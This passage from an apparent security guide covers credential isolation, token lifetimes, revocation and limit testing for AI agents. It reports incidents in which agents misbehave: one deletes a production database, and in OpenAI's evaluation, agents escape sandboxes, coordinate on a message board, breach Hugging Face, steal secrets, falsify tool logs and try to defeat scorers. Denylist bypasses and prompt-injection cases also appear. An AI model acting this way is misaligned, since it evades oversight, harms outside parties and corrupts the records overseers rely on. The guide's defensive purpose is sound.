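| Shell history | Someone types a key as part of a command | Delete the history, and enter keys at a prompt instead |
| Mounted home folder | Cloud tools, Git and SSH (a remote login tool) keep their logins there | Mount one project folder instead |
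| Cloud metadata address | The cloud platform offers access keys to programs on the server | Block the address |

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) notes that commands often receive cloud keys "simply because the harness scrubbed nothing". Making the folder that holds a key read-only doesn't help, because a thief only has to read the key. Deleting the shell history isn't always enough, because a key passed as part of a command is also visible in the computer's list of running processes, as Docker's *Manage credentials* warns.

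According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code has a setting that blocks access to chosen credential files and removes chosen environment variables before a sandboxed command runs. The sandbox doesn't cover Claude's own file tools, so Claude may still be able to open a password file that a team has blocked only for shell commands.

Passwords also shouldn't share a file with ordinary settings, because an agent often has a good reason to open that file. The coding assistant in Udinmwen's report leaked production passwords after reading entire configuration files repeatedly over ten sessions.

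The booking company can avoid most of these problems by building its VM image on a machine that has never held production credentials. A program should still search each new image for text that looks like a key, since an engineer may add one while fixing something else.

### One database write through three designs

The agent still has to change booking 4471 from two rooms to one, so some program has to log in to the database. A vault stores credentials and hands out temporary ones. A proxy adds the credential after the request has left the sandbox. A broker makes the call itself, and the agent only tells it what to do. (Some vendors use "broker" for all three.)

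| | Vault | Proxy | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the write | The vault creates a database account for the task and sends its password into the sandbox | The sandbox receives a placeholder | The sandbox receives no credential |
| The agent's request | A database command that sets the rooms to 1 | The same command | A tool call: booking 4471, one room |
| Login | The agent's database program sends the password | The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real password | The broker uses its own password |
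| Command that reaches the database | The one the agent wrote | The one the agent wrote, if the proxy allows it | One that the company's engineers wrote in advance |
| Credential that could leak from the sandbox | A password that works until it expires | A placeholder that the database rejects | None |

**The vault** is the easiest option to add to existing software, since most database programs already expect a password. But the agent may be able to read that password throughout the task. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls this "authorization by exposure", because the system lets the agent act by giving it a reusable credential.

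Lynch and Panchal's *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets* describes a design that uses a tool server to keep the database password away from the model. The agent sends its delegated token to the tool server, which uses it to get a temporary password from the vault, queries the database and returns the results. In the sample exchange, a request for permission to read products returns a token that also permits writing and deleting them, so engineers should check the token they receive as well as the request. HashiCorp, which makes Vault, has also announced "ceiling policies", which cap what an agent can do for any user, however senior.

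A proxy lets the agent write its own commands without holding a working credential. In Docker's version, the sandbox contains a placeholder, and a proxy on the host adds the real key to requests to approved addresses. If the agent sends the placeholder to an attacker, the attacker gets nothing useful.

Kenney and colleagues tested a similar product made by their employer, Corvic AI. From inside the sandbox, they looked for credentials in environment variables and 12 common file locations, and sent requests to three services that repeat back whatever they receive. They found no credential, yet an authenticated request to GitHub succeeded. All 16 checks gave the expected result. They didn't test redirects or a hostile service at an approved address, so the result covers only the simpler ways of stealing a key.

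A service can also return the key, for example in an error message that repeats the request. When Docker's proxy has inserted a custom secret, it checks the response for the key and masks it in several common encodings. It can miss some cases, such as a key split across two fields.

Docker's proxy adds credentials only to encrypted web requests, which most databases don't use. The booking company would have to program its bookings gateway, which already receives every database command, to add the database credentials.

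**The broker** gives the agent the least freedom. The agent supplies a booking number and a room count, and the broker puts them into a fixed command. An injected instruction to delete the customers table fails because the broker has no such operation. Anthropic's deployment guidance notes that this design also avoids decrypting the agent's traffic, since the service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request.

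Yu and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which each approval covers a single operation:

1. The agent proposes an operation, *o*, in a standard form.
2. An authorizer reviews it and signs a grant that contains a hash of the operation, H(*o*), and a fresh value, *r*, which prevents reuse.
3. A custodian, which holds the encrypted credential, checks the grant, unlocks the credential and performs that operation.
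4. The agent receives only the result.

The protocol adds less than a millisecond to each call, not counting the time the authorizer takes. The authorizer can be a program, so the booking company wouldn't have to go back to people answering thousands of prompts a day. The program that already reviews each dry run could sign the grants for routine corrections.

Yu and colleagues also rated ten other designs and found that none had all four properties they consider essential. Their own design did best, which isn't surprising because they wrote the criteria. The comparison is still useful because it shows that the vaults and proxies they rated didn't tie a user's approval to one specific operation.

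The company should use a proxy for the booking agent's reads, because the queries vary with the fault the agent is investigating, and a broker for its writes, because most corrections take one of a few forms. The harness already runs outside the VM, so it can hold the task's token and attach it to both kinds of request.

Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that this protection depends on every use of a credential going through the broker. If an old copy of the database password is still in a settings file, the agent can bypass the broker.

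### Two arrangements at Anthropic

Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain, the operating system's protected password store, and they never enter the VM. The VM receives a separate session token with fewer permissions, which Anthropic says can be withdrawn without affecting the user's credentials. Code inside the VM can presumably still read the session token, so the token could leak, but the damage would be limited.

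The web version of Claude Code protects code pushes (uploads of code changes to a shared project) in a similar way. The sandbox holds only a credential for Anthropic's GitHub proxy, which adds the real token after checking that the push goes to the permitted branch. An attacker who stole the sandbox's credential couldn't use it to log in to GitHub. But a hijacked agent could still push harmful code to the permitted branch, so someone has to review that branch before merging it.

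### Misusing authority the agent never sees

An AI agent can do harm with a credential it can't read, because the proxy or broker will use the credential on its behalf. For example, Docker Sandboxes by default forwards access to the user's SSH agent, a program that uses private keys to prove the user's identity. According to Docker, the keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can use the SSH agent to authenticate or sign data. If the network rules allow the connection, a hijacked AI agent could therefore log in to a server as the user without obtaining the key.

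Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. A privileged program acts for several parties and uses one party's authority to carry out another's request. In 1988, Norm Hardy described such a program as one that "serves two masters and carries some authority from each", and *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* applies his description to agents. An agent's first master is the person who set the task, and the second may be whoever wrote a document the agent has read.

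*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user permitted only reading. The finance agent's tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can confirm which program requested the payment, but not that a stranger's email prompted it.

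Kenney and colleagues estimated how much moving credentials out of reach helps by scoring eight threats from 1 to 25 for likelihood and impact. The score fell from 20 to 4 for sending a credential to the wrong service, from 25 to 12 for prompt injection, and only from 20 to 15 for a connection with too many permissions. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the pattern makes sense because hiding a credential doesn't reduce its permissions.

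Hardy's remedy was for the caller to pass a capability, which identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The booking company's task token is similar because it names the one booking the agent may change. If the broker enforces that limit, the agent can choose the correction but not the booking. A malicious guest could still get the agent to make a wrong correction to the guest's own booking, so the broker also has to check that the new room count matches the payments.

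### A valuable target

A broker holds many credentials in one place, so an attacker who takes it over gets far more than one task's token. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway for language models that can add credentials to requests. In October 2026, attackers reached it through a similar tool inside the company. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that in May the company had accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running agents. It removed the file but didn't cancel the key.

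An attacker used that key to obtain an access token for all of LiteLLM's code projects, then released a version containing malware that stole users' credentials. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports three stolen GitHub tokens. Users downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available. The attacker was trying stolen AWS logins within about four and a half hours of the release.

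Many gateways are exposed even without such an attack. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how the security company Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. The booking company should run its broker on a separate machine that only the harness and the sandboxes can reach, and give it narrow credentials, so that an attacker who takes over the broker doesn't gain control of the whole database.

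The broker is also a point of failure. When it goes down, running tasks can't write anything, while an authorization server outage delays only new tasks. Lynch and Panchal list two drawbacks of creating a new database account for each request: it depends on the vault being available, and it requires extra database connections. The alternative is a shared password that the vault changes regularly, but then the database's logs can't show which task made a change.

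Caching keys reduces the dependence on a password manager. Docker's proxy can fetch keys from a password manager and keeps them for 55 minutes by default, so a short outage of the password manager may go unnoticed. But when someone changes a key there, the proxy may keep using the old one until its cached copy expires.

### An adapter for each service

Services expect credentials in different places, so each one needs its own settings. Docker includes settings for 11 services, mostly model providers. For others, someone has to specify the address, the header and the format of the key. Even the built-in GitHub settings don't cover GitHub's package registry, which needs a separate entry.

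Mistakes in an adapter usually stop the connection from working. In Kenney and colleagues' test, a connection to FRED, an economic data service, failed because the product put the key in a header, while FRED required it in the web address. No credential leaked, but an engineer under deadline pressure might work around such a failure by pasting the key into the sandbox.

A broker needs an adapter for each operation, while a proxy needs only one per service. If the booking agent corrects room counts, dates and guests' names, engineers have to write and test three operations, and the agent has to pass any other fault to an employee. The hotel chain's permanent key needs only one operation, the availability check. If the chain changes its interface, engineers have to update the code in only one place.

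## Choosing how long a token lasts and how to withdraw it

If a token leaks, a thief can use it until it expires or someone withdraws it. A shorter lifetime gives the thief less time, but the agent then has to request new tokens more often, and a task can fail at each request.

### Half the lifetime on average

Suppose a token lasts for a time T and a thief copies it at a random moment, s after it was issued. The thief has T − s left. The average over all values of s from 0 to T is:

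(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (T − s) ds = T/2

On average, a stolen 90-day key stays usable for 45 days after the theft, a one-hour token for 30 minutes, and a 15-minute token for 7.5 minutes.

In the worst case, a malicious program is already running when the token arrives and copies it at once, so the thief can use it for its full lifetime, T. The calculation also assumes that the key stops working on day 90. If the 90 days are only company policy and the employee responsible forgets to replace the key, the thief can keep using it.

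### What each lifetime costs the booking agent

The table applies this to the booking company's 200 daily tasks of 20 minutes each. The last column uses an invented failure rate of 0.1% for token requests and assumes that the harness doesn't retry.

| Token lifetime | Tokens per task | Unused time after the task | Average time left for a thief | Valid tokens at any moment | Tasks broken per day |
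|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1 | 40 minutes | 30 minutes | 8.3 | 0.2 |
| 20 minutes | 1 | None | 10 minutes | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 15 minutes | 2 | 10 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 minutes | 4 | None | 2.5 minutes | 2.8 | 0.8 |

With 60-minute tokens, someone who copied every token at a random moment would get about eight working ones, although fewer than three tasks would be running. The 15-minute token does worse than the 20-minute one in every column except the thief's average time, because the task needs a second 15-minute token, which remains valid for ten minutes after the task ends.

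If failures were independent, a single retry would cut the broken tasks in the last row from 0.8 a day to about one every three years. But if the server is down, the retry will usually fail too. During a ten-minute outage, tasks with 20-minute tokens could finish, while about two of the nearly three tasks running on 5-minute tokens would have to stop.

The 20-minute token is the best choice here, mainly because the tasks vary so little in length. If some took 25 minutes, the company could issue 30-minute tokens and withdraw each one when its task ended, or keep the 20-minute tokens and let the harness renew them.

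### What expiry can't stop

PocketOS's agent deleted the production database in nine seconds, so even a 5-minute token would have lasted long enough for the deletion. An agent makes its own mistakes while it is working, when its token has to be valid, so a narrow scope protects against those mistakes much more than a short lifetime does.

A limit on the number of calls can also help. *AGENTCAP* (2026) proposes tokens with a call budget, which a gateway checks before each action. If the booking agent's token allowed two writes, one for the correction and one to undo it, an agent stuck in a loop couldn't keep changing the booking, though its first write could still be wrong.

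Expiry also achieves little if the agent can renew its token at any time. The agent then effectively has standing access, and so does anyone who takes control of it. This is easy to overlook with OAuth because a server can issue a short-lived access token along with a longer-lived refresh token, which can be exchanged for new access tokens. A company that counts only the access token's lifetime will underestimate how long an attacker could keep access.

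### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from companies that used Drift, an AI chat agent for business websites. Salesloft, which owned Drift, later said in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* that the attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June. They then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained why it kept the tokens there. None of these accounts attributes the break-in to the chat agent's model.

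*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of what followed. From 8 to 18 August, the attackers exported large amounts of data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. They searched this data for more credentials, including AWS keys and passwords. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

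The internet company Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of its own case. An attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days studying its contents. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. The revocation came three days later, and Cloudflare learned of the theft three days after that.

Many of the stolen tokens were months old, according to Okta, which sells identity software and so stands to gain from the claim. A one-hour token that could not be renewed would have expired long before the attackers finished exploring. But they had also stolen refresh tokens, so short-lived access tokens alone would probably not have stopped them.

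Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. It also began replacing the secrets for its connected services every week. The attacker had used the stolen credential for about four and a half days, so weekly replacement would have had roughly a 65% chance of interrupting the theft. An attacker who knew the schedule could have skipped the exploration and copied everything on the first day.

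### How long leaked secrets stay valid

Salesloft revoked the tokens 12 days after the first known misuse, but most leaked credentials stay valid much longer. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.6 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such secrets, also retested a set that had been valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% a year later. At that pace, half of the remaining ones would stop working in about eight years.

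ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reports a much lower figure, a median of 94 days to deal with a secret leaked on GitHub. The two figures may differ because this median can leave out secrets that nobody has dealt with.

Credentials leaked on live websites also stay public for a long time. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites for credentials to 14 services, tested each candidate with a harmless request, and found 1,748 that worked. They estimated from older copies of the pages that these credentials had been public for 12 months on average. After they emailed the owners, about half disappeared within two weeks.

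Even a security agency can be slow to withdraw leaked credentials. A contractor for CISA, the American agency that co-wrote the guidance on agents, left dozens of the agency's credentials in a public GitHub project for almost six months, including administrator keys for three AWS servers. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that nine automated alerts went unanswered, and that CISA took more than 48 hours to invalidate the AWS keys after a reporter told it about them. CISA blamed the complexity of its connections with partners and said it had to write a response plan for this kind of leak during the incident. Its logs showed no use of the leaked credentials outside its own systems. Temporary AWS keys that lasted 12 hours would have expired months before the reporter contacted CISA.

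Attackers can move much faster than this. *Compromised in 90 seconds* (CyberDesserts, 2026) describes a five-day test with decoy AWS keys on exposed AI systems. Attackers tried most of the stolen keys in under 90 seconds, though the test was small and used systems that attackers already scan. *How an Exposed AWS Access Key Can Lead to Full Account Takeover* (Rudgers, 2026) describes a real case in which attackers went from finding a key to full control of an AWS account in less than ten minutes.

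If a token lasts T minutes and is stolen at a random moment, the chance that it has at least d minutes left is 1 − d/T. A thief who needs 90 seconds would have enough time with a 20-minute token in 92.5% of cases, and with a 5-minute token in 70%. A thief who needs ten minutes would succeed half the time with the 20-minute token and never with the 5-minute one. Short lifetimes therefore work well against slow thieves and unnoticed leaks, but automated attacks are often quick enough to finish before the token expires.

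Removing a leaked credential from public view doesn't stop it from working, so the owner has to cancel it at the service that accepts it. Chen and colleagues found 107 code projects whose owners had deleted exposed credentials from agent skills, but more than 50 copies made by other people still contained the same credentials.

### Withdrawing a token before it expires

Revocation means withdrawing a credential before it expires. It is difficult with a self-contained token such as the booking agent's JWT. A service can check such a token without contacting the authorization server, which is fast and works during an outage, but the service will then accept a revoked token until it expires.

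To fix this, the service has to consult something that can change. The company has three basic options:

| What the gateway checks | How long a withdrawn token still works | Effect of an authorization server outage |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Until it expires | Running tasks continue until they need a new token |
| Also a list of withdrawn tokens, updated every 30 seconds | Up to 30 seconds | Running tasks continue, but new withdrawals may not arrive |
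| Also the authorization server, for every command | Only for commands already under way | Every task stops |

*AGENTCAP* combines the signature with live checks at the gateway for whether the token has been revoked, how much of its call budget remains and which agent is presenting it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens that last about five minutes and that agents have to refresh. It also describes an accumulator, a short published value that represents all the valid tokens. When the issuer removes a token, the value changes and the token no longer passes a check against it.

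The booking company should use a list of withdrawn tokens. It has only one gateway, so the authorization server can send each withdrawal directly to it. The gateway can delete an entry once the token would have expired, so the list never covers more than the last 20 minutes with 20-minute tokens, compared with three months for 90-day keys. Checking each of the 6,000 daily tool calls live would also add little load, at one check every 14 seconds on average, but a short outage would then interrupt tasks that could otherwise finish.

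In *AGENTCAP*, a token that an agent delegates to a helper can't expire later than the token it came from. But if someone withdraws the original after five minutes, the helper's token may still have 15 minutes left, so the gateway also has to check whether the original is still valid.

### Permissions that outlast their purpose

An agent often needs a permission for only part of a task but keeps it until the end. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is named for this leftover access and presents PORTICO, a program that removes it. PORTICO sits between a coding agent and its tools and follows a written contract for each task.

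In one example, an agent has to add a setting to a program's main file and carry it through to a second file. At first it can use only the main file and its tests. When it asks for the second file, PORTICO confirms that the contract allows this and gives the agent a handle, a temporary reference to that file alone. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle. The agent may still have the file's name, but the old handle no longer works.

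Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten tasks. PORTICO refused all ten later attempts to reuse a permission, while the other version allowed them all. In six tests with a live model, covering file changes, code history and network access, PORTICO blocked every late action and the other version allowed every one. Because the agent was told to reuse the old permission, the tests show that revocation works but not how often an agent would try this unprompted.

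Withdrawing permissions can also block legitimate work. Across 42 further runs on real code projects, the agent completed 31 with PORTICO and all 42 without revocation. Some contracts withdrew a permission too early or gave the agent no way to get it back, and in other runs the model didn't request it again.

The agent can't restore a permission by claiming to need it. PORTICO requires a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval or the start of a new phase that the surrounding software has confirmed. It also ignores the agent's statement that a subtask is complete and relies on evidence such as a test that PORTICO itself ran.

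The booking agent spends most of each task reading. The harness could start it with a read-only token and request write access only after the review program has passed the dry run. If the correction and the final checks take two minutes, the agent has write access for two minutes per task instead of 20. This adds a second token request to each task, so at the invented failure rate, failed requests would break about 0.4 tasks a day instead of 0.2 if the harness didn't retry.

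### Work that continues after the token is gone

Suppose the company later lets the agent arrange refunds. At 14:10 the agent queues one, and at 14:12 a supervisor notices a mistake and withdraws the agent's token. At 14:15 the payment program reads the queue, logs in with its own credential and pays the guest. The revocation worked, but it didn't stop the refund, because the request was already queued for a program that didn't need the agent's token.

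Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list other ways an agent's authority can survive, including scheduled jobs, reservations, webhooks (automatic messages from one service to another) and credentials the agent obtained earlier. They point out that the usual signs of a successful shutdown don't rule these out. A service may confirm that it received a request to cancel a task while some of the work continues. When a process ends on the company's machine, jobs it started elsewhere may keep running.

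Their protocol withdraws the authority behind the whole task in three stages:

1. The company marks the authority as withdrawn, so no program can issue new tokens or start new jobs under it.
2. Each service that could still act puts up a "fence", a check just before the final action that rejects work under the old authority.
3. The company accounts for everything that was in transit between services, such as a message that had left one queue and not yet reached the next.

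The result is one of three answers: the authority can cause no further actions, it still can, or nobody can tell. If a service doesn't reply, the answer is unknown, however long the company waits. In Zhu and Wang's tests, a late action went through in both runs that relied on cancellation alone, and in the one run that withdrew the authority without a fence. The fence blocked it in both runs that used one. Zhu and Wang designed these small simulated cases to show the problem.

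The fence for the refund queue can be simple. Each entry records the task that created it, and the payment program checks that the task's authority is still valid just before it pays. The company has to add the same check to every program that later carries out work for the agent. If an outside service offers no such check, no expiry and no way to see pending jobs, the company can't be sure that withdrawing the agent's authority will stop its pending jobs there.

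Withdrawing too much access is also a problem. If one agent works on two tasks, shutting it down because of the first also interrupts the second. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that records who has delegated authority to whom. When someone withdraws one delegation, a shared agent keeps its access only if another valid delegation supports it.

New credentials are the hardest things to find after an agent's token expires or is withdrawn. An agent with permission to create a cloud server may receive a login for it that doesn't expire with the token. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on a read-only machine and receives one with an administrator's credential. Checks on the purchase find nothing wrong because the price and payment were correct. A refund would return the money but might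 leave the credential working. The paper proposes quarantining anything an agent acquires until a program has established what the acquired resource can do and a separate check has approved it.

The booking company can avoid this by denying its agent's database account permission to create accounts, scheduled jobs or triggers, none of which the agent needs. A company whose agents need to create servers should have a program record each new credential with its task number, so that someone can cancel all of a task's credentials together.

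### Renewing a token during a long task

Some tasks take longer than a token should last. Suppose the booking company asks its agent to check all of its bookings for duplicates, and this takes eight hours. With a single eight-hour token, a thief who stole it would have four hours on average to use it. With 20-minute tokens, the average falls to ten minutes, but the task needs 24 tokens. At the invented failure rate, the task would then have about a 2.4% chance of breaking without retries. With 5-minute tokens, the task would need 96, and its chance of breaking would rise to about 9%.

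The harness can reduce this risk by renewing early. If it requests the next token after 15 minutes, it has five minutes to retry before the old one expires, which is enough to get through a short outage.

The authorization server should renew the token only if all of these conditions hold:

- The task is still open, and nobody has stopped it.
- The platform still attests that the right process is running.
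- The employee who requested the task still has the right to do so.
- The task is within its call budget and has made progress since the last renewal.
- The total time is below a fixed limit, here ten hours. After that, a person has to approve an extension.

The server can check all five conditions without asking the model, which matters because a hijacked agent would reply that it needed more time. The third condition is easy to forget. Okta imagines an auditor asking why an agent read customer data on day 45, when its task had ended on day 10 and the employee had left on day 30. It would be true that the token was valid for 90 days, but that wouldn't justify the access.

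If the server refuses to renew, the agent has to stop without leaving a booking half changed. The harness can handle this in four steps:

1. It starts no new write when the token has less than a minute left.
2. It completes the current transaction or cancels it, which also releases any locked rows.
3. It saves a list of the bookings it has finished, outside the VM, and deletes the token.
4. When the task resumes, it gets a new token and repeats the dry run for any correction that was waiting.

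The harness should pause in the same way when a task is waiting for a person's approval. Otherwise, it might keep renewing a token all night for an agent that has nothing to do.

If the connection fails just before a pause, the outcome of the last correction may be unknown. Before continuing, the harness should query the gateway with the request's idempotency key to check whether the correction went through.

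## Checking that the limits hold and responding when they fail

A limit can stop working without anyone noticing, because an agent's ordinary tasks rarely involve the actions the limit forbids. The booking agent has no reason to contact an outside website, so if a network change removed the block, it would keep correcting bookings as usual. To check that a limit still works, the company has to attempt a forbidden action.

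### Six tests for the booking agent

An engineer writes most of these tests as a script that runs inside a fresh VM under the agent's account, because running it from a laptop would only test the laptop's permissions. Tests that try to change data use dummy bookings in production, so a failure doesn't harm any guests.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Present the staging credentials to the production gateway and database | Both refuse and log the attempt | Either one accepts them |
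| Contact an outside website, another company server and the cloud metadata address, each from its own VM | Every attempt fails, and the harness stops the task | A reply arrives, or the task carries on |
| Send a command with a token that expired a minute ago, over a connection opened before it expired | The gateway refuses | The command goes through |
| Use a token for one dummy booking to change another | The gateway refuses | The second booking changes |
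| Log in with a planted decoy credential | An alarm with the task number reaches the person on call within five minutes | No alarm, or one that nobody reads |
| Restore the latest backup to an empty server with no outside connections | The booking software starts, and the newest bookings are at most a few minutes old | Data is missing, or the restore takes longer than the company can afford |

If the VM has lost its network connection, every forbidden request fails and the script reports a pass, even if the limits don't work. The script should pair each forbidden request with a permitted one, such as reading a dummy booking, and count the result only if the permitted request works. Every few months, an engineer should also switch off one rule in staging to check that the script detects the change.

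The decoy is a login that looks useful but gives access to nothing. The harness saves it where the agent has no reason to look, such as an old settings file, and uses a different decoy in each VM so that operators can tell which task set off the alarm. Nobody has a legitimate use for the decoy, so a single attempt to use it justifies stopping the task. It would catch an agent that goes looking for a more powerful token, as PocketOS's did, only if the agent tried the decoy, and it can't catch an agent that does damage with the token it was given.

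### How often to repeat them

If a change opens a gap at a random moment between two tests, the gap stays open for half the interval on average before the next test. With monthly tests, that is about 15 days, or 3,000 booking tasks. With nightly tests, it is 12 hours, or 100 tasks.

The first five tests take a few minutes, so the company can run them every night. It should also run them after any change to the image, the network, the gateway, the database accounts or the harness. A full restore takes longer, so the company could test it weekly. A failed test should block new tasks until someone has fixed the fault, because otherwise a busy team will put off the repair.

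A script checks only the routes its writers thought of. To look for others, the company can have a second agent attack a staging copy, as long as the copy has no internet access. The UK AI Security Institute's agents had internet access in July.

### What 1,709 lists of banned commands missed

Many teams try to control a coding agent with a denylist, a list of commands it may not run. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) tested 1,709 of these lists, containing 13,332 rules in total. The lists came from public projects that use Claude Code, Codex or the open-source agent OpenCode.

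Chen and Lin tested whether each list blocked what its author evidently meant to block. If a list banned one command that deletes files, for example, they assumed that the author wanted to prevent deletion and looked for other commands on a standard Linux system that delete files. A language model proposed candidates, and a candidate counted only if a program ran it in a sandbox and confirmed that it had the forbidden effect.

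They did this for seven file operations, including reading, deleting and copying. The range that Rashidi cites, 69.0% to 98.6%, is the share of lists that tried to block an operation but missed at least one command for it. The true figures may be higher, because the model probably missed some commands too. Well-known projects did better on some operations, but the share was above 44.4% in every popularity group.

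To block reading fully, each list would need 217 more commands on average, and new software can bring more. The lists were more likely to miss less-known commands, though Chen and Lin found that public help pages describe what most of the missed commands do. The study took three hours and $25 in model fees, so an attacker could easily afford to examine one company's list in the same way.

The study is a good reason to test rules by trying to get around them. Rashidi found that none of the surveyed papers on isolation had tested its own defence with this kind of search. The study is also a reason to prefer allowlists, although Chen and Lin didn't test any. If an engineer forgets an allowlist entry, a legitimate task fails and somebody complains, whereas a forgotten denylist entry causes no trouble until an agent uses the missing command. An allowlist can still permit too much if one of its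 commands has many uses, so the booking company relies on database permissions, which apply whichever command the agent runs.

### How OpenAI's sandboxes came to share a way out

In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes and then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report traces the problem to May, and one shared service caused much of it.

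In the evaluations that led to the break-in, each agent ran in its own container with no direct internet access. Agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let the containers use Artifactory, a package service it hosted internally. The service could reach the internet to fetch packages, many containers used it with the same credential, and agents could write to it. The containers were therefore isolated only as long as the service did nothing except deliver packages.

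On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't get and left a note in the package service asking for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service.

OpenAI had several warnings:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage |
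| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | The package service had failed under the agents' activity, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
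| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service | Began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

The rebuild in early July closed the known route and removed the shared credential from new work. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within minutes of midnight (UTC) agents were on the internet again through the rebuilt service. They had a new message board later that day. OpenAI had fixed a flaw, but every sandbox could still write to a service with internet access, which was what had made the flaw dangerous.

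On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. They still worked, so the agent posted them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and download four private code projects. If the owners had cancelled the 14 credentials, the agents would have lost one way in, though they might have found another.

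Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

The alert at 12:03 on 19 July was about OpenAI's own systems, which agents were also attacking. At about 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including some for its monitoring tool. Just over an hour later, the agents took control of a server outside their container. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. If they had paused everything within half an hour of the alert, they would probably have prevented both the theft of the secrets and the server takeover. On 20 July, responders searching the agents' files found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

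The agents were working on the hacking evaluation ExploitGym. Its 198 unsolved tasks made up nearly all the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be persistent, and agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. An agent with an impossible task and plenty of time has a reason to test its surroundings. The booking company should therefore count it as a success when its agent correctly reports that a booking can't be corrected.

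The agents had hacking tasks and ran without the usual cyber safeguards, as in the AI Security Institute's test, so the incident is a poor guide to how an office agent would behave. But it wasn't unique. Meta, like Anthropic, said in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### What the outside investigators found

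Investigators from METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. It differs from OpenAI's account on three points.

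OpenAI's technical report says that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had found a general way to produce the answers within hours, but believed that the scorer would also check how they got them. It didn't, so a large part of the attack was aimed at getting past a check that OpenAI wasn't using. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account, describes the same mistake.

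**Impossible tasks.** OpenAI's figure of 22% is the share of tasks that no model had solved. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's developers that 30–40% can't be solved in the intended way. Both figures could be right, because a model can reach the correct answer another way and OpenAI's scorer would accept it.

**Logs.** OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The cases they found were small and obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. A company therefore shouldn't rely on a single record of what an agent did. The booking company can compare the harness's log with the gateway's, which the VM can't alter, and investigate any database command that appears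 in only one.

Wijk and colleagues also suggest that luck helped end the attack. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI chose the dates for this investigation and agreed on its questions. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs would work. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The findings are valuable evidence of what the agents did, but they don't show that OpenAI's new design is safe.

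### Layers that fail separately

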